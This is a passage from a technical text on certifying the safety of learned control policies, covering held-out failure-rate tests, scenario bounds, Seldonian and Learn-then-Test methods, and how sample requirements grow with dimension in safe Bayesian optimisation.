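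A zero-failure test rejects many good policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound allows for some failures. With r failures in n runs, the policy passes if a policy with failure rate p would produce r or fewer failures with probability at most δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

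where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For p = 1% and δ = 0.05, the test has these properties:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. If the tester plans 299 runs but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a policy with a 1% failure rate passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

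Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler upper bound on the failure rate, r/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, compare the two for 10 failures in 100 runs and δ equal to one in a million, where the Hoeffding-type bound is 36.3% and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 30.5%. The difference is much larger for rare failures. With no failures and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality needs 14,979 runs to show that the rate is at most 1%, fifty times as many as the exact calculation. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when a run produces a cost instead of a pass or fail. If the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 100, the same 14,979 runs give an upper bound on the mean cost that is 1 above the observed average.

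### What a test of one policy leaves out

Once the policy is fixed, each run is like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, so these formulas don't contain the dimension, a Lipschitz constant or an RKHS norm. The number of runs needed is the same whether the policy has one parameter or a billion. The formulas assume only that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

In the cart example, measuring the chosen action directly takes far fewer readings than certifying a path to it. To certify the gain 0.7 from the seed, the learner has to measure at 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. With δ divided among five intervals, each gain takes 43 readings, for a total of 215. A tester who goes straight to the gain 0.7 and relies on the sub-Gaussian assumption usually needs only one reading. The guaranteed lower bound is then the reading minus 0.245, which is positive 94% of the time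 when the true value is 0.4. The learner takes the extra 214 readings so that it never tries a gain before certifying it.

The held-out certificate is also narrower. It does not cover the gain 0.69. If it is based on a count of failures, it allows up to a fraction p of future runs to fail, and it applies only if those runs have the same distribution as the test runs.

### Reusing exploration data

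The count of 299 is valid only if the tester fixes the policy before seeing the test data. Suppose a learner tries 1,000 candidate policies 299 times each while exploring, and every candidate fails in 2% of runs, twice the allowed rate. Any given candidate has a 0.24% chance of a perfect record, but if the records are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one candidate has one. A learner that picks such a candidate and treats its exploration record as the test will certify an unacceptable policy. If the learner instead runs that candidate another 299 times, the candidate has a 0.24% chance of passing.

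The confidence bounds used for safe expansion don't have this problem, because they hold for all actions and rounds at once. A union bound can give a test of many candidates the same protection. To test 1,000 candidates, the tester limits the probability of falsely accepting each one to δ/1,000, which raises the count from 299 to 986. The count grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

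But 986 is the number of runs per candidate. In a simulator, the tester can record 986 sets of random conditions and expose every candidate to them. On a physical system that can't repeat its conditions, each candidate needs its own runs, so 1,000 candidates need 986,000. The tester needs far fewer runs if they choose a candidate using one set of data and test only that candidate on another 299 runs.

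### Optimising over continuous parameters

A union bound over individual candidates doesn't work when a policy has continuous parameters, because there are infinitely many candidates. The scenario approach solves this for convex problems. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) presents it as a method for convex optimisation with infinitely many constraints. The designer draws N random conditions, called scenarios, and finds the best parameters that satisfy the constraint in all of them. Tokmak and colleagues rely on related theory when they use scenarios to bound measurement noise.

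With d parameters, at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and removing the others would not change it. The remaining N − d scenarios therefore act as a test of a policy that only d scenarios selected. Since we don't know in advance which d these will be, a crude proof applies a union bound over all C(N, d) possibilities:

C(N, d) · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵈ ≤ δ.

For d = 10, p = 1% and δ = 0.05, this requires about 7,700 scenarios. The sharper theorem that Shang and You cite replaces the left-hand side with the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N runs, which brings the number down to 1,568. This equals the number of runs needed to certify a fixed policy when the test allows nine failures. A Chernoff bound on the same probability gives the simpler sufficient condition

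N ≥ (2/p)(d + ln(1/δ)),

which comes to about 2,600. With 100 parameters it comes to about 20,600, so the cost grows linearly with the dimension.

The theorem requires the constraint to be convex in the parameters for every scenario and the optimisation problem to have a unique solution. Most neural network policies don't meet the convexity condition. *A Scenario Approach for Non-Convex Control Design* (Grammatico, 2016) obtains similar sample counts for a wide class of non-convex problems, with a guarantee for all feasible solutions within a set whose complexity the designer chooses beforehand. Another option is VC theory, which measures how flexible a class of constraints is. According to *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024), this approach is meant to approximate the whole feasible set, whereas the scenario approach deals only with the solution.

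A fresh test works without convexity, but it doesn't always save data. An optimiser pushes the parameters up against the constraints, so a policy designed on N scenarios, d of which determine it, typically fails in about d/N of new ones. With ten parameters and 1,000 scenarios, that is 1%. Such a policy has only a 7% chance of getting through 299 fresh runs without a failure, and raising that chance to 50% would take about 4,200 design scenarios. In this case, designing the policy on the 1,568 scenarios that the convex theorem requires is a better use of data.

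Shang and You give a bound that combines the number of scenarios that determined the solution with the number of failures in a separate test. In their study of a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, the bound depended mainly on the scenario count when the test was small and on the test results when it was large.

### Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm can itself keep choosing a policy separate from testing it. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) describe algorithms for which the user provides a measure c(θ) that is positive when policy θ behaves unacceptably. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the algorithm must return an output for which c is at most zero. They call algorithms with this guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

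Their regression algorithm shows the usual design:

1. It divides the data into a selection set with 20% of the examples and a test set with the other 80%.
2. It uses the selection set to find one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. Since it knows the size of the test set, it can estimate how much margin the candidate will need.
3. It computes an upper confidence bound on c(θ) from the test set. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

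With this division, a test of 299 runs requires 374 runs in total. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the selection step works. A poor candidate only makes the algorithm more likely to return no solution.

Thomas and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to compute a bound for each policy separately and then choose among those that appear safe. If each bound fails with probability δ, the probability of returning an unsafe policy can be as large as δ times the number of policies, up to 1. The same problem arises if a user responds to "No Solution Found" by testing new candidates on the old test set. After five attempts with δ = 0.05, the union bound guarantees only that the error probability is at most 25%.

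Returning no solution is acceptable only if there is a fallback, such as a patient's current treatment. An algorithm that never returns a solution satisfies the definition, so an algorithm's guarantee is informative only if we also know how often it finds a solution.

The algorithms in the main experiments often use Student's t-test instead of Hoeffding's inequality. The t-test needs far less data, but its guarantee is only approximate, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it quasi-Seldonian. It is a poor choice for bounding the rate of rare failures. If the first ten runs all succeed, the sample variance is zero, and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate, while the exact bound is 26%.

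In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the policy determined how much insulin a person should inject before a meal, and each day provided one example. The algorithm could replace the initial policy only if it was confident that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often did. By the zero-failure formula, 200 trials without a failure put the chance of a harmful change in the simulator below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The algorithm found improvements with one to five months of data, compared with three to six months in an earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017).

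### Learn then Test

A Seldonian algorithm usually tests one candidate. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) certifies as many as the data allow. For each candidate, the method tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds a limit α by computing a p-value, which is small when the data contradict the hypothesis. If all n examples have zero loss, the p-value is at most (1 − α)ⁿ, the same expression as in the zero-failure test.

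The method then combines the p-values so that the probability of accepting even one unacceptable candidate is at most δ. The user can choose any accepted candidate, for instance the one with the best payoff on the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them together. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that without a correction, this probability is 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ for N independent tests of unacceptable candidates. With δ = 0.05, the probability is 40% for ten candidates and 99% for a hundred.

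The union bound is the simplest correction, but fixed-sequence testing can make it unnecessary. The tester orders the candidates before seeing the data, tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first one that does not pass. To accept any unacceptable candidate, the tester must first accept the earliest unacceptable one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. Ten gains tested in order from lowest to highest take 299 runs each for a limit of 1%, compared with 528 under the union bound.

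The guarantee holds for any order, even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence. A bad order only makes the test stop too soon. If low and high gains are safe but those in between aren't, the test will probably stop at the unsafe gains and miss the safe ones beyond them. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, dividing δ among them.

### Certifying training data for offline reinforcement learning

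In offline reinforcement learning, a learner trains a policy from recorded episodes without interacting with the system. *Certified Safety Curation*, published in September 2026, uses Learn then Test to certify a training set. A model trained on comparisons between short clips gives every episode a safety score. A labeller then checks whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes exceeded its cost budget. The method uses these labels to look for a score threshold above which at most a fraction α of the episodes are over budget, with α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1 in the main experiments. The learner imitates the episodes that score above the threshold.

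The thresholds form a fixed sequence, beginning with the top 15% of scores, which includes about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. If at most 4 of those 30 are over budget, the method can certify that the unsafe fraction is at most 25%. It could not certify a limit of 5% even if all 30 were safe, because 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 is more than δ. In the paper, no task passed at a limit of 5% and almost none did at 10%.

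The method certified 4 of 15 benchmark tasks at 25%. On the other 11, it trained on a cautious selection and reported that it had no certificate. The policies' average cost stayed within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. Imitating only the episodes known to be safe did about as well, but it requires a label for every episode.

Across random draws of the labelled episodes, the method issued a false certificate in at most 7.8% of draws on any task, below the permitted 10%. But this rate counts false certificates as a share of all draws, so it can be small even if most certificates are false. On one task, the method certified in fewer than 1% of draws, and all those certificates were false. The paper therefore estimates how often the method would certify a task and uses this to bound the chance that a given certificate is false. For example, if the method certifies a task in half of all draws,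 at most 20% of those certificates can be false.

More labels would not help on tasks where every threshold leaves more than 25% of episodes unsafe, because the probability of certification stays at or below δ regardless of the number of labeled episodes.

A certificate for the training set doesn't carry over to the policy. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, well below the limit, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The paper also tested the trained policies on new episodes. In its Clopper-Pearson analysis, the rate of exceeding the budget, pooled over all tasks, was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for imitation of all the data. A pooled rate doesn't certify any individual task, since some can be much worse than the average. A separate bound on the expected cost certified 10 of the 15 policies in every repetition. All labels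 came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the experiments don't test how well human labellers would do.

### When the test itself could do harm

Held-out certification may cause the harm it is meant to prevent, because the policy being tested may be unsafe. A tester who requires zero failures can stop at the first one, which limits the damage to one failure per rejected candidate. That may be tolerable if the cart hits a rubber buffer, but not if a patient is injured.

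Logged data require no new trials, but a different policy produced them. Importance sampling, which Thomas and colleagues used for the diabetes problem, corrects for this by giving more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Suppose a run has ten decisions between two actions, the old policy chose at random, and the new one picks a particular action 90% of the time. A run in which all ten decisions match that action gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357. The average squared weight is 141, so roughly 141 logged runs are worth one fresh run of the new policy. The number of runs needed still doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it does depend on the length of the run and how much the policies differ. If the old policy never took an action that the new one takes, the log contains no evidence about that action.

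A simulator can provide thousands of harmless runs, but the certificate applies only to the simulator. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the total variation distance between real and simulated runs, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If 2,995 successful simulated runs certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% in the simulator and the distance is 0.05, the bound for the real system is 5.1%. More simulated runs cannot bring that bound below 5%, and someone has to justify the 0.05 with real data or knowledge of the system.

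The tester can also restrict real trials to actions that a region certificate already covers. For the cart, 322 readings certify all the gains under the Lipschitz assumption, and another 299 runs at the chosen gain test its failure rate. If L is correct, the clearance g is above the threshold at that gain with probability at least 95%, although individual runs may still fail if conditions vary. If L is wrong, the runs may be dangerous, but the held-out test's error probability remains valid. The held-out test can't extend the region because it includes only actions that the learner has already certified.

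### Changed conditions and rare failures

A valid certificate can become wrong if conditions change after the test. Suppose the cart fails in 0.1% of runs on a dry track and 20% on a wet one. If 2% of the test runs are wet, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a certificate that the rate is below 1% is correct. If 20% of runs are wet after deployment, the failure rate rises to 4.1%.

A tester can allow for this by assuming that no condition becomes more than w times as common as it was in the test. The failure rate after deployment is then at most w times the test rate. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% after deployment with w = 10, the tester has to certify a rate of at most 0.1% in the test, which takes 2,995 runs instead of 299. The guarantee excludes conditions that never occurred in the test, since no finite w covers them.

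A low failure rate can also be inadequate when the policy runs many times. For 10,000 runs to have a 95% chance of no failures, the failure rate has to be about five in a million, and certifying that rate takes 584,000 test runs without a failure. At these levels, each future run requires about 58 successful test runs. Such tests are rarely possible on physical systems, so claims about very rare failures have to rely on additional assumptions about how the system works.

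### Certifying that a policy succeeds with probability one

No number of successful runs can show that a policy's failure rate is exactly zero, because a policy that fails with probability p below 1 still has a positive chance, (1 − p)ⁿ, of succeeding in all n independent runs. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (October 2026), Akshay, Bansal and Mahla asked what else a tester would need to know to certify that a fixed policy eventually reaches a target with probability one. The system has finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities.

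Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function V that gives each state a non-negative rank. Outside the target, the expected rank must fall by at least a fixed positive amount at each step. Since the rank can't become negative, the policy can't avoid the target forever. In a finite system, such a function exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability one from every state.

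Sampling alone can't produce this certificate within a fixed budget. Suppose one state leads to the target with a small probability e in each step and otherwise leads back to itself. Until the tester sees the transition to the target, the data look the same as if the state were a trap. Seeing it with probability 1 − δ takes at least ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − e)) samples, the same formula as for the zero-failure test. For e = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is again 2,995. Since e can be arbitrarily small, no sample budget that depends only on δ and the numbers of states and actions is always enough. Akshay and colleagues show that checking a proposed certificate has the same difficulty.

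The problem becomes solvable if the tester knows a lower bound p_min on all non-zero transition probabilities. The method estimates the transition probabilities and uses the expected time to the target as V. Let D be the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the target. The theorem guarantees that V is also valid for the real system if the errors in all the estimated probabilities add up to less than

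(p_min/2)ᴰ / D.

With p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the total error must be below 0.00000006. Estimating a single probability of 0.1 that accurately takes more than 10¹³ samples. The sample bound grows exponentially with D, and Akshay and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth is necessary.

The tester doesn't need exponentially many samples if it can sample from any state directly and doesn't insist on the expected time as the certificate. Whether the policy reaches the target with probability one depends only on which transitions are possible, so the tester needs to see one transition from each state that leads closer to the target. With 100 states, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 73 samples per state are enough, or 7,300 in total. The tester can then use the distances in the observed transitions to build V, which gives each state a rank. If the largest distance is 5, the rank rises by 100,000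 for the first step away from the target, then by 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10. From distance 4, a 10% chance of moving closer lowers the expected rank by 10, while a 90% chance of moving to distance 5 raises it by 9, so the rank falls by at least 1 on average. The same calculation works at every distance. If the tester can only start from one initial state, however, some states may be so hard to reach that it again needs exponentially many samples.

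The experiments by Akshay and colleagues also suggest that their accuracy condition is stricter than necessary. They computed certificates for seven small systems and then changed the transition probabilities slightly. The certificate remained valid in all seven cases, but the condition held in only four. In a system with 100 states, one rare transition raised the longest expected time to the target to about 10,667 steps, and the condition failed by a wide margin. The researchers chose the changes themselves instead of estimating the probabilities from samples, so the experiments don't measure how many samples certification takes.

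## How the number of samples grows with dimension

Certifying a safe region takes more measurements with every added parameter, because the region grows. An engineer who tunes ten gains at once, for example, has to show that combinations of all ten are safe. Testing a finished policy on held-out data does not require more measurements as parameters are added.

### Covering a cube with smaller cubes

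Suppose the cart's controller has d gains, each between 0 and 1, and the safety function is again 0.4 everywhere. Keep L = 2, and let the distance between two settings be the largest difference in any single gain (the maximum norm). An interval of width 0.1 at one setting then certifies every setting whose gains each differ from it by at most 0.15. Seven points per axis give a grid of 7ᵈ settings. For all the intervals to hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, each setting needs 8 ln(2·7ᵈ/0.05) measurements, rounded up.

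| Gains d | Settings | Measurements at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 46 | 322 |
| 2 | 49 | 61 | 2,989 |
| 3 | 343 | 77 | 26,411 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 108 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 186 | 53 billion |

Nearly all the growth comes from the number of settings, since the measurements at each one only rise from 46 to 186.

This grid is wasteful in high dimensions because neighbouring cubes overlap. The learner can instead use four points per axis (0.15, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90) and one intermediate setting to get from each grid setting to the next. For ten gains this takes 2.1 million settings and 306 million measurements.

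The number of samples grows exponentially with dimension however they are arranged, even without noise. An exact reading of 0.4 certifies settings up to 0.2 away. The settings in which every gain is 0, 0.5 or 1 are at least 0.5 apart, so one reading can certify at most one of them. There are 3ᵈ such settings, so ten gains need at least 59,049 exact readings. With Euclidean distance and the same L, each reading certifies a ball rather than the larger cube that contains it. Comparing volumes shows that ten gains then need at least 68 million settings at a tolerance of 0.1.

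### How fast the information gain grows

A smooth kernel can reduce these numbers, and how much it helps depends on how slowly the maximum information gain γ_T grows. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, bound γ_T using the eigenvalues of the kernel. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives the resulting growth rates for the two most common kernels:

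squared-exponential: γ_T = O((log T)^(d+1))

Matérn: γ_T = O(T^(d/(2ν+d)) · (log T)^(2ν/(2ν+d)))

The parameter ν sets the smoothness of the Matérn kernel, and a larger ν means smoother functions.

A rough count explains both formulas. A kernel decomposes functions into patterns of increasing complexity, each with an eigenvalue that limits how much the pattern can contribute. T readings can reveal a pattern only if its eigenvalue is above roughly 1/T. For a Matérn kernel, the m-th eigenvalue falls as m^(−(2ν+d)/d), so about T^(d/(2ν+d)) patterns matter. For the squared-exponential kernel, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as exp(−c·m^(1/d)) for some constant c, so at most about (log T)ᵈ patterns matter, and each contributes information on the order of log T.

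*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Krause and colleagues, 2009) gave the original bound for Matérn kernels, which was much looser than the newer one. It grew as the number of readings raised to the power d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). With ν = 2.5, d = 5 and a million readings, the original bound is about 139,000 and the newer one is 1,000, ignoring logarithms and constants.

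For the squared-exponential kernel, the dimension d appears only in the exponent of log T, where T is the number of readings. Srinivas and colleagues concluded that the kernel's smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality", which is true for very long runs. With all constants set to 1, (log T)^(d+1) falls below T at about 93 readings in two dimensions, 24 million in five and 5 × 10¹⁷ in ten. In shorter runs, the formula exceeds the number of readings and provides no useful limit.

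*Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) derives lower bounds on γ_T, so a better proof would not remove this growth. The bounds give a tight rate for kernels whose eigenvalues fall faster than exponentially.

### Where the expansion theorem gives no bound

The theorem for the expansion phase requires T ≥ K · β²γ, where K = C₁(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε². Since β² grows in proportion to γ, this is roughly T ≥ Kγ². With the Matérn rate, and leaving out logarithms, the condition becomes

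T^((2ν−d)/(2ν+d)) ≥ K, or T ≥ K^((2ν+d)/(2ν−d)).

If d ≥ 2ν, the power of T on the left is zero or negative, so a longer run doesn't help. The theorem gives no bound in five or more dimensions for ν = 2.5, or in three or more for ν = 1.5.

The exponent is already large just before this point. In their two-dimensional simulations, Sui and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.2, which gives an exponent of 11. Halving the tolerance then multiplies K by 4 and the number of rounds by 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, whereas plain averaging would need only four times as many readings.

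The theorem gives a bound for the simulations because they used a finite grid of 625 actions. In the worst case, measuring one action gives no information about any other, and γ_T is at most ½ · 625 · ln(1 + T/(625λ)). With a tolerance of 0.1, a noise level and regulariser λ of 0.0025, B = 1 and a multiplier that suits the model, the condition holds at about 15 trillion rounds. A simpler learner could measure each certified action 21 times, take every step that the Lipschitz constant allows, and repeat this with the newly certified actions. It would reach the same tolerance with at most 625 × 21 = 13,125 readings. In this example, the theorem's bound therefore doesn't reflect any saving in samples from the smoothness that the kernel assumes.

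### What newer confidence bounds repair

Part of the problem is the multiplier β, which newer bounds can reduce. Whitehouse and colleagues match the regulariser λ to the smoothness of the kernel. A larger λ reduces the information gain to about (T/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)), but it raises the allowance for shrinkage in proportion to B√λ. The two effects balance when λ is about T^(d/(2ν+2d)). Suppose we use this λ and count the rounds with wide intervals over the whole run, as in the sharper version of the expansion proof. The number of rounds is then proportional to

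(1/ε²)^(1 + d/ν),

up to logarithmic factors. This is finite in every dimension. For ν = 1.2 and d = 2, the exponent falls from 11 to 2.67.

The learner can do better still if the errors in its readings do not influence where it measures, because the logarithmic multiplier of Hu and Simchi-Levi then applies, under their conditions on the kernel. A safe learner can arrange this one stage at a time:

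1. It keeps the certified set fixed and always measures where the standard deviation is largest. This choice ignores the values of the readings.
2. When all intervals on the set are at most ε wide, it adds every action that the Lipschitz constant allows.
3. It discards the readings and starts again on the larger set.

Each stage takes on the order of (1/ε²)^(1 + d/(2ν)) readings, up to logarithmic factors. The number of stages is at most the number of steps needed to cover the reachable safe set. For the cart with d gains, covering that set takes seven steps in any dimension, because all gains can rise by 0.15 in the same step.

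*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) addresses the same weakness in algorithms like GP-UCB. Data thinning generally means splitting data into independent parts. The result concerns the payoff lost during a run, so applying it to safe expansion would require another proof.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved lower bounds for algorithms that may measure anywhere. To find an action within ε of the best one, any algorithm needs on the order of

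(σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν)

readings in the worst case for a Matérn kernel. The idea is to hide a narrow bump in an otherwise flat function. The norm bound B prevents a bump of height ε from being much narrower than (ε/B)^(1/ν), which leaves about (B/ε)^(d/ν) places where it could be. Ruling out each place takes on the order of σ²/ε² readings.

The same argument applies to certification, with a dip in place of the bump. Suppose g is above the threshold by a margin m everywhere. Before certifying the whole region, a learner has to rule out a dip of depth m in each of about (B/m)^(d/ν) places. The exponent is the dimension d divided by the smoothness ν, so there are fewer places to check when g is smoother. If B is ten times the margin and d = 10, there are on the order of 10¹⁰ places for ν = 1 and 10⁴ for ν = 2.5.

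The lower bound grows with 1/ε at the same rate as the number of readings in a single stage of the staged method. The next table shows the factor by which the number of readings grows when the tolerance is halved, ignoring logarithms.

| Smoothness and dimension | Expansion theorem | Regulariser matched to the kernel | Staged method and lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 2.5, d = 1 | 8 | 7 | 5.3 |
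| ν = 2.5, d = 2 | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| ν = 1.2, d = 2 | 4.2 million | 40 | 13 |
| ν = 2.5, d = 4 | 262,144 | 37 | 12 |
| ν = 2.5, d = 5 | no bound | 64 | 16 |
| ν = 2.5, d = 10 | no bound | 1,024 | 64 |

For Matérn kernels, the number of samples must grow exponentially with d/ν unless the problem has further structure. The condition d < 2ν comes from the way the theorem combines its bounds.

The gap is wider for the squared-exponential kernel. In the lower bound, the second factor becomes (log(B/ε))^(d/2), which is only about 65 for B/ε = 10 and d = 10. The upper bounds contain a logarithm raised to the power d + 1. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* finds that the information gain implied by this lower bound has the wrong leading exponent, and suggests that this is probably because the 2017 proof uses Fourier transforms.

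### Linear constraints

The number of samples no longer grows exponentially with d if g is known to be linear, because g then has only d + 1 unknown coefficients. Suppose the cart has ten gains, and the seed set contains the origin and the ten settings in which one gain is 0.1 and the others are 0. From measurements at these 11 settings, the learner can extrapolate to all 1,024 corners of the cube. About 210,000 readings bring the error at every corner below 0.2 with probability at least 95%. Since the true value is 0.4, all corners then pass, and so does every setting between them.

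The number of samples grows roughly as d³, where d is the dimension. Two factors of d come from extrapolating in more directions, and the third comes from the logarithm of the number of corners. The learner could reduce the total considerably by measuring further out as soon as it has certified settings there.

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list two earlier algorithms that optimise safely under unknown linear constraints. The first, from 2019, needs on the order of d³/ε³ measurements for a convex objective. The second, from 2020, needs d²/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors and also handles non-convex objectives. Both use noisy gradients of the objective, which provide more information than its values alone. Convex optimisation from noisy values with known constraints needs at least on the order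 of d²/ε² measurements. Usmanova and colleagues knew of no lower bound for the safe version with unknown constraints.

### Four ways to use structure

Most safety functions are not linear, but many have some simpler structure that a learner can use. LineBO searches along one line at a time (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, 2019). SafeCtrlBO models a function of many gains as a sum of simpler functions (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, 2024). HdSafeBO compresses the parameters into fewer dimensions (Wei, Yi and colleagues, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, 2024). LB-SGD moves towards a local optimum (Usmanova and colleagues).

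| Method | Structure it relies on | Safety guarantee | Guarantee about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineBO | payoff varies in few directions, or the search starts near an optimum | that of SafeOpt, on each line | convergence without constraints, none with them |
| SafeCtrlBO | sums of functions of a few gains each | joint safety | near-optimal in the reachable region, after an expansion phase that may be exponentially long |
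| HdSafeBO | an embedding that preserves distances | each trial separately | a bound on expected total violation |
| LB-SGD | smooth functions with known smoothness constants | joint safety | local optimum, or global if the problem is convex |

### Searching along lines

LineBO searches along a line in a random direction through the best setting found so far, moves to the best setting on that line, and repeats. The safe version uses SafeOpt for each search. A line needs only a small grid, whereas a full grid in ten dimensions with 25 points per axis has 95 trillion settings. Searching on a line also reduces the condition d < 2ν to 1 < 2ν, so the expansion theorem gives a bound for any ν above ½.

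In LineBO, the number of readings per line does not depend on the dimension, but the number of lines grows with the effective dimension dₑ, the number of independent directions in which the payoff varies. LineBO does not need dₑ as an input. Near a smooth maximum, the payoff is within ε of the best inside a ball whose radius is on the order of √ε, and a random line hits that ball with a probability on the order of ε^((dₑ−1)/2). For ε = 0.01, the search therefore needs on the order of 100 lines if dₑ = 3 and 10¹⁰ if dₑ = 11, even if the controller has many more parameters that do not affect the payoff.

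The search progresses faster if it starts in a region where the payoff curves downwards in every direction. A random direction then captures on average 1/d of the squared gradient, so the number of lines needed grows only in proportion to d. For the squared-exponential kernel, Kirschner and colleagues derive an error of order d^(3/2) · √(log T/T) after T readings. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of d³/ε² readings, up to logarithms, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the readings needed by eight.

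These rates are for optimization without safety constraints. With constraints, LineBO's searches all remain safe, but they may miss parts of the safe region that SafeOpt would reach. In a U-shaped safe region, for example, a straight line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe settings. Kirschner and colleagues point out that a convex safe region avoids this problem.

The method was tested on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a large X-ray source that operators have to retune regularly. Machine experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters to tune. The safety constraint was a lower limit on the pulse energy, because the electron loss monitors were out of use. Each step averaged ten measurements, and the machine runs at 25 pulses per second. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the search had found a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting gave, and the safe version had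 stayed above the limit.

The laser suits LineBO because measurements are easy to take in large numbers. 600 steps correspond to 6,000 individual readings. The evidence for 40 parameters is a single successful run. In the comparison with Nelder–Mead, a standard search method among accelerator operators, each method ran only twice.

### Adding up simple functions

In an additive model, g is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few gains. The simplest case has one function per gain: g(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). The learner can then vary one gain at a time and infer g for any combination of gains.

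For the cart with ten gains, the method measures at the origin and at six other points on each axis, so it needs 61 settings instead of the full grid of 282 million. To estimate g at any other grid setting, it adds the averages from ten axis points and subtracts nine times the average at the origin. The errors in these averages add up, so each average must be very accurate. With about 56,000 readings at the origin and 2,533 at each of the other 60 settings, the intervals at all grid settings are at most 0.1 wide with probability at least 95%. This takes 208,000 readings in total instead of 53 billion, but the result is valid only if the gains do not interact.

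SafeCtrlBO can include interactions between two or more gains. If its squared-exponential kernel has M terms that each involve at most q gains, the information gain grows as M · (log T)^(q+1). For ten gains and all 45 pairs, the rate is 45 · (log T)³, compared with (log T)¹¹ for the ordinary kernel.

The additive structure lowers the sample bound only for the optimisation phase. The expansion theorem of Wang and colleagues still requires the learner to measure on a fine grid over all dimensions, so the number of samples is a product with one factor per gain. For ten gains with range 1 and length scale 0.2, a kernel amplitude of 1, a tolerance of 0.1, a multiplier of 2 and noise-free readings, the theorem requires 633 points per axis, or about 10²⁸ in total.

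In practice, SafeCtrlBO expands the region by measuring at its boundary, where the model is least certain. Wang and colleagues prove that this matches a search among expanders only if a geometric condition holds, and otherwise treat it as a heuristic. They compared SafeCtrlBO with other safe methods on test functions of two, six and ten variables, using 150 or 200 trials per run. No safe method violated a threshold. SafeCtrlBO remained competitive in six and ten dimensions, while LineBO improved slowly because it could search only a few lines in the trials allowed. An optimiser without safety constraints made 12,557 unsafe trials on the ten-variable function (63% of its total).

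A second test tuned the six gains of an electric motor, with five runs of 100 trials for each method. SafeCtrlBO's best controller scored 28.8, compared with 23.7 for the runner-up and 11.7 for the initial controller. Most of the 39 threshold violations concerned performance rather than damage, and none involved the limit on signal energy that protected the hardware. This experiment doesn't test the benefit of low-order structure, because the kernel included interactions among all six gains.

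### Compressing the parameters and relaxing safety

HdSafeBO embeds the parameters in a lower-dimensional space and searches there. The embedding should preserve distances, so that a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on distance gives the same predictions in both spaces. A 50-dimensional space cannot preserve all distances in a 1,000-dimensional one, so the search covers only the parameter settings that the embedding can reproduce.

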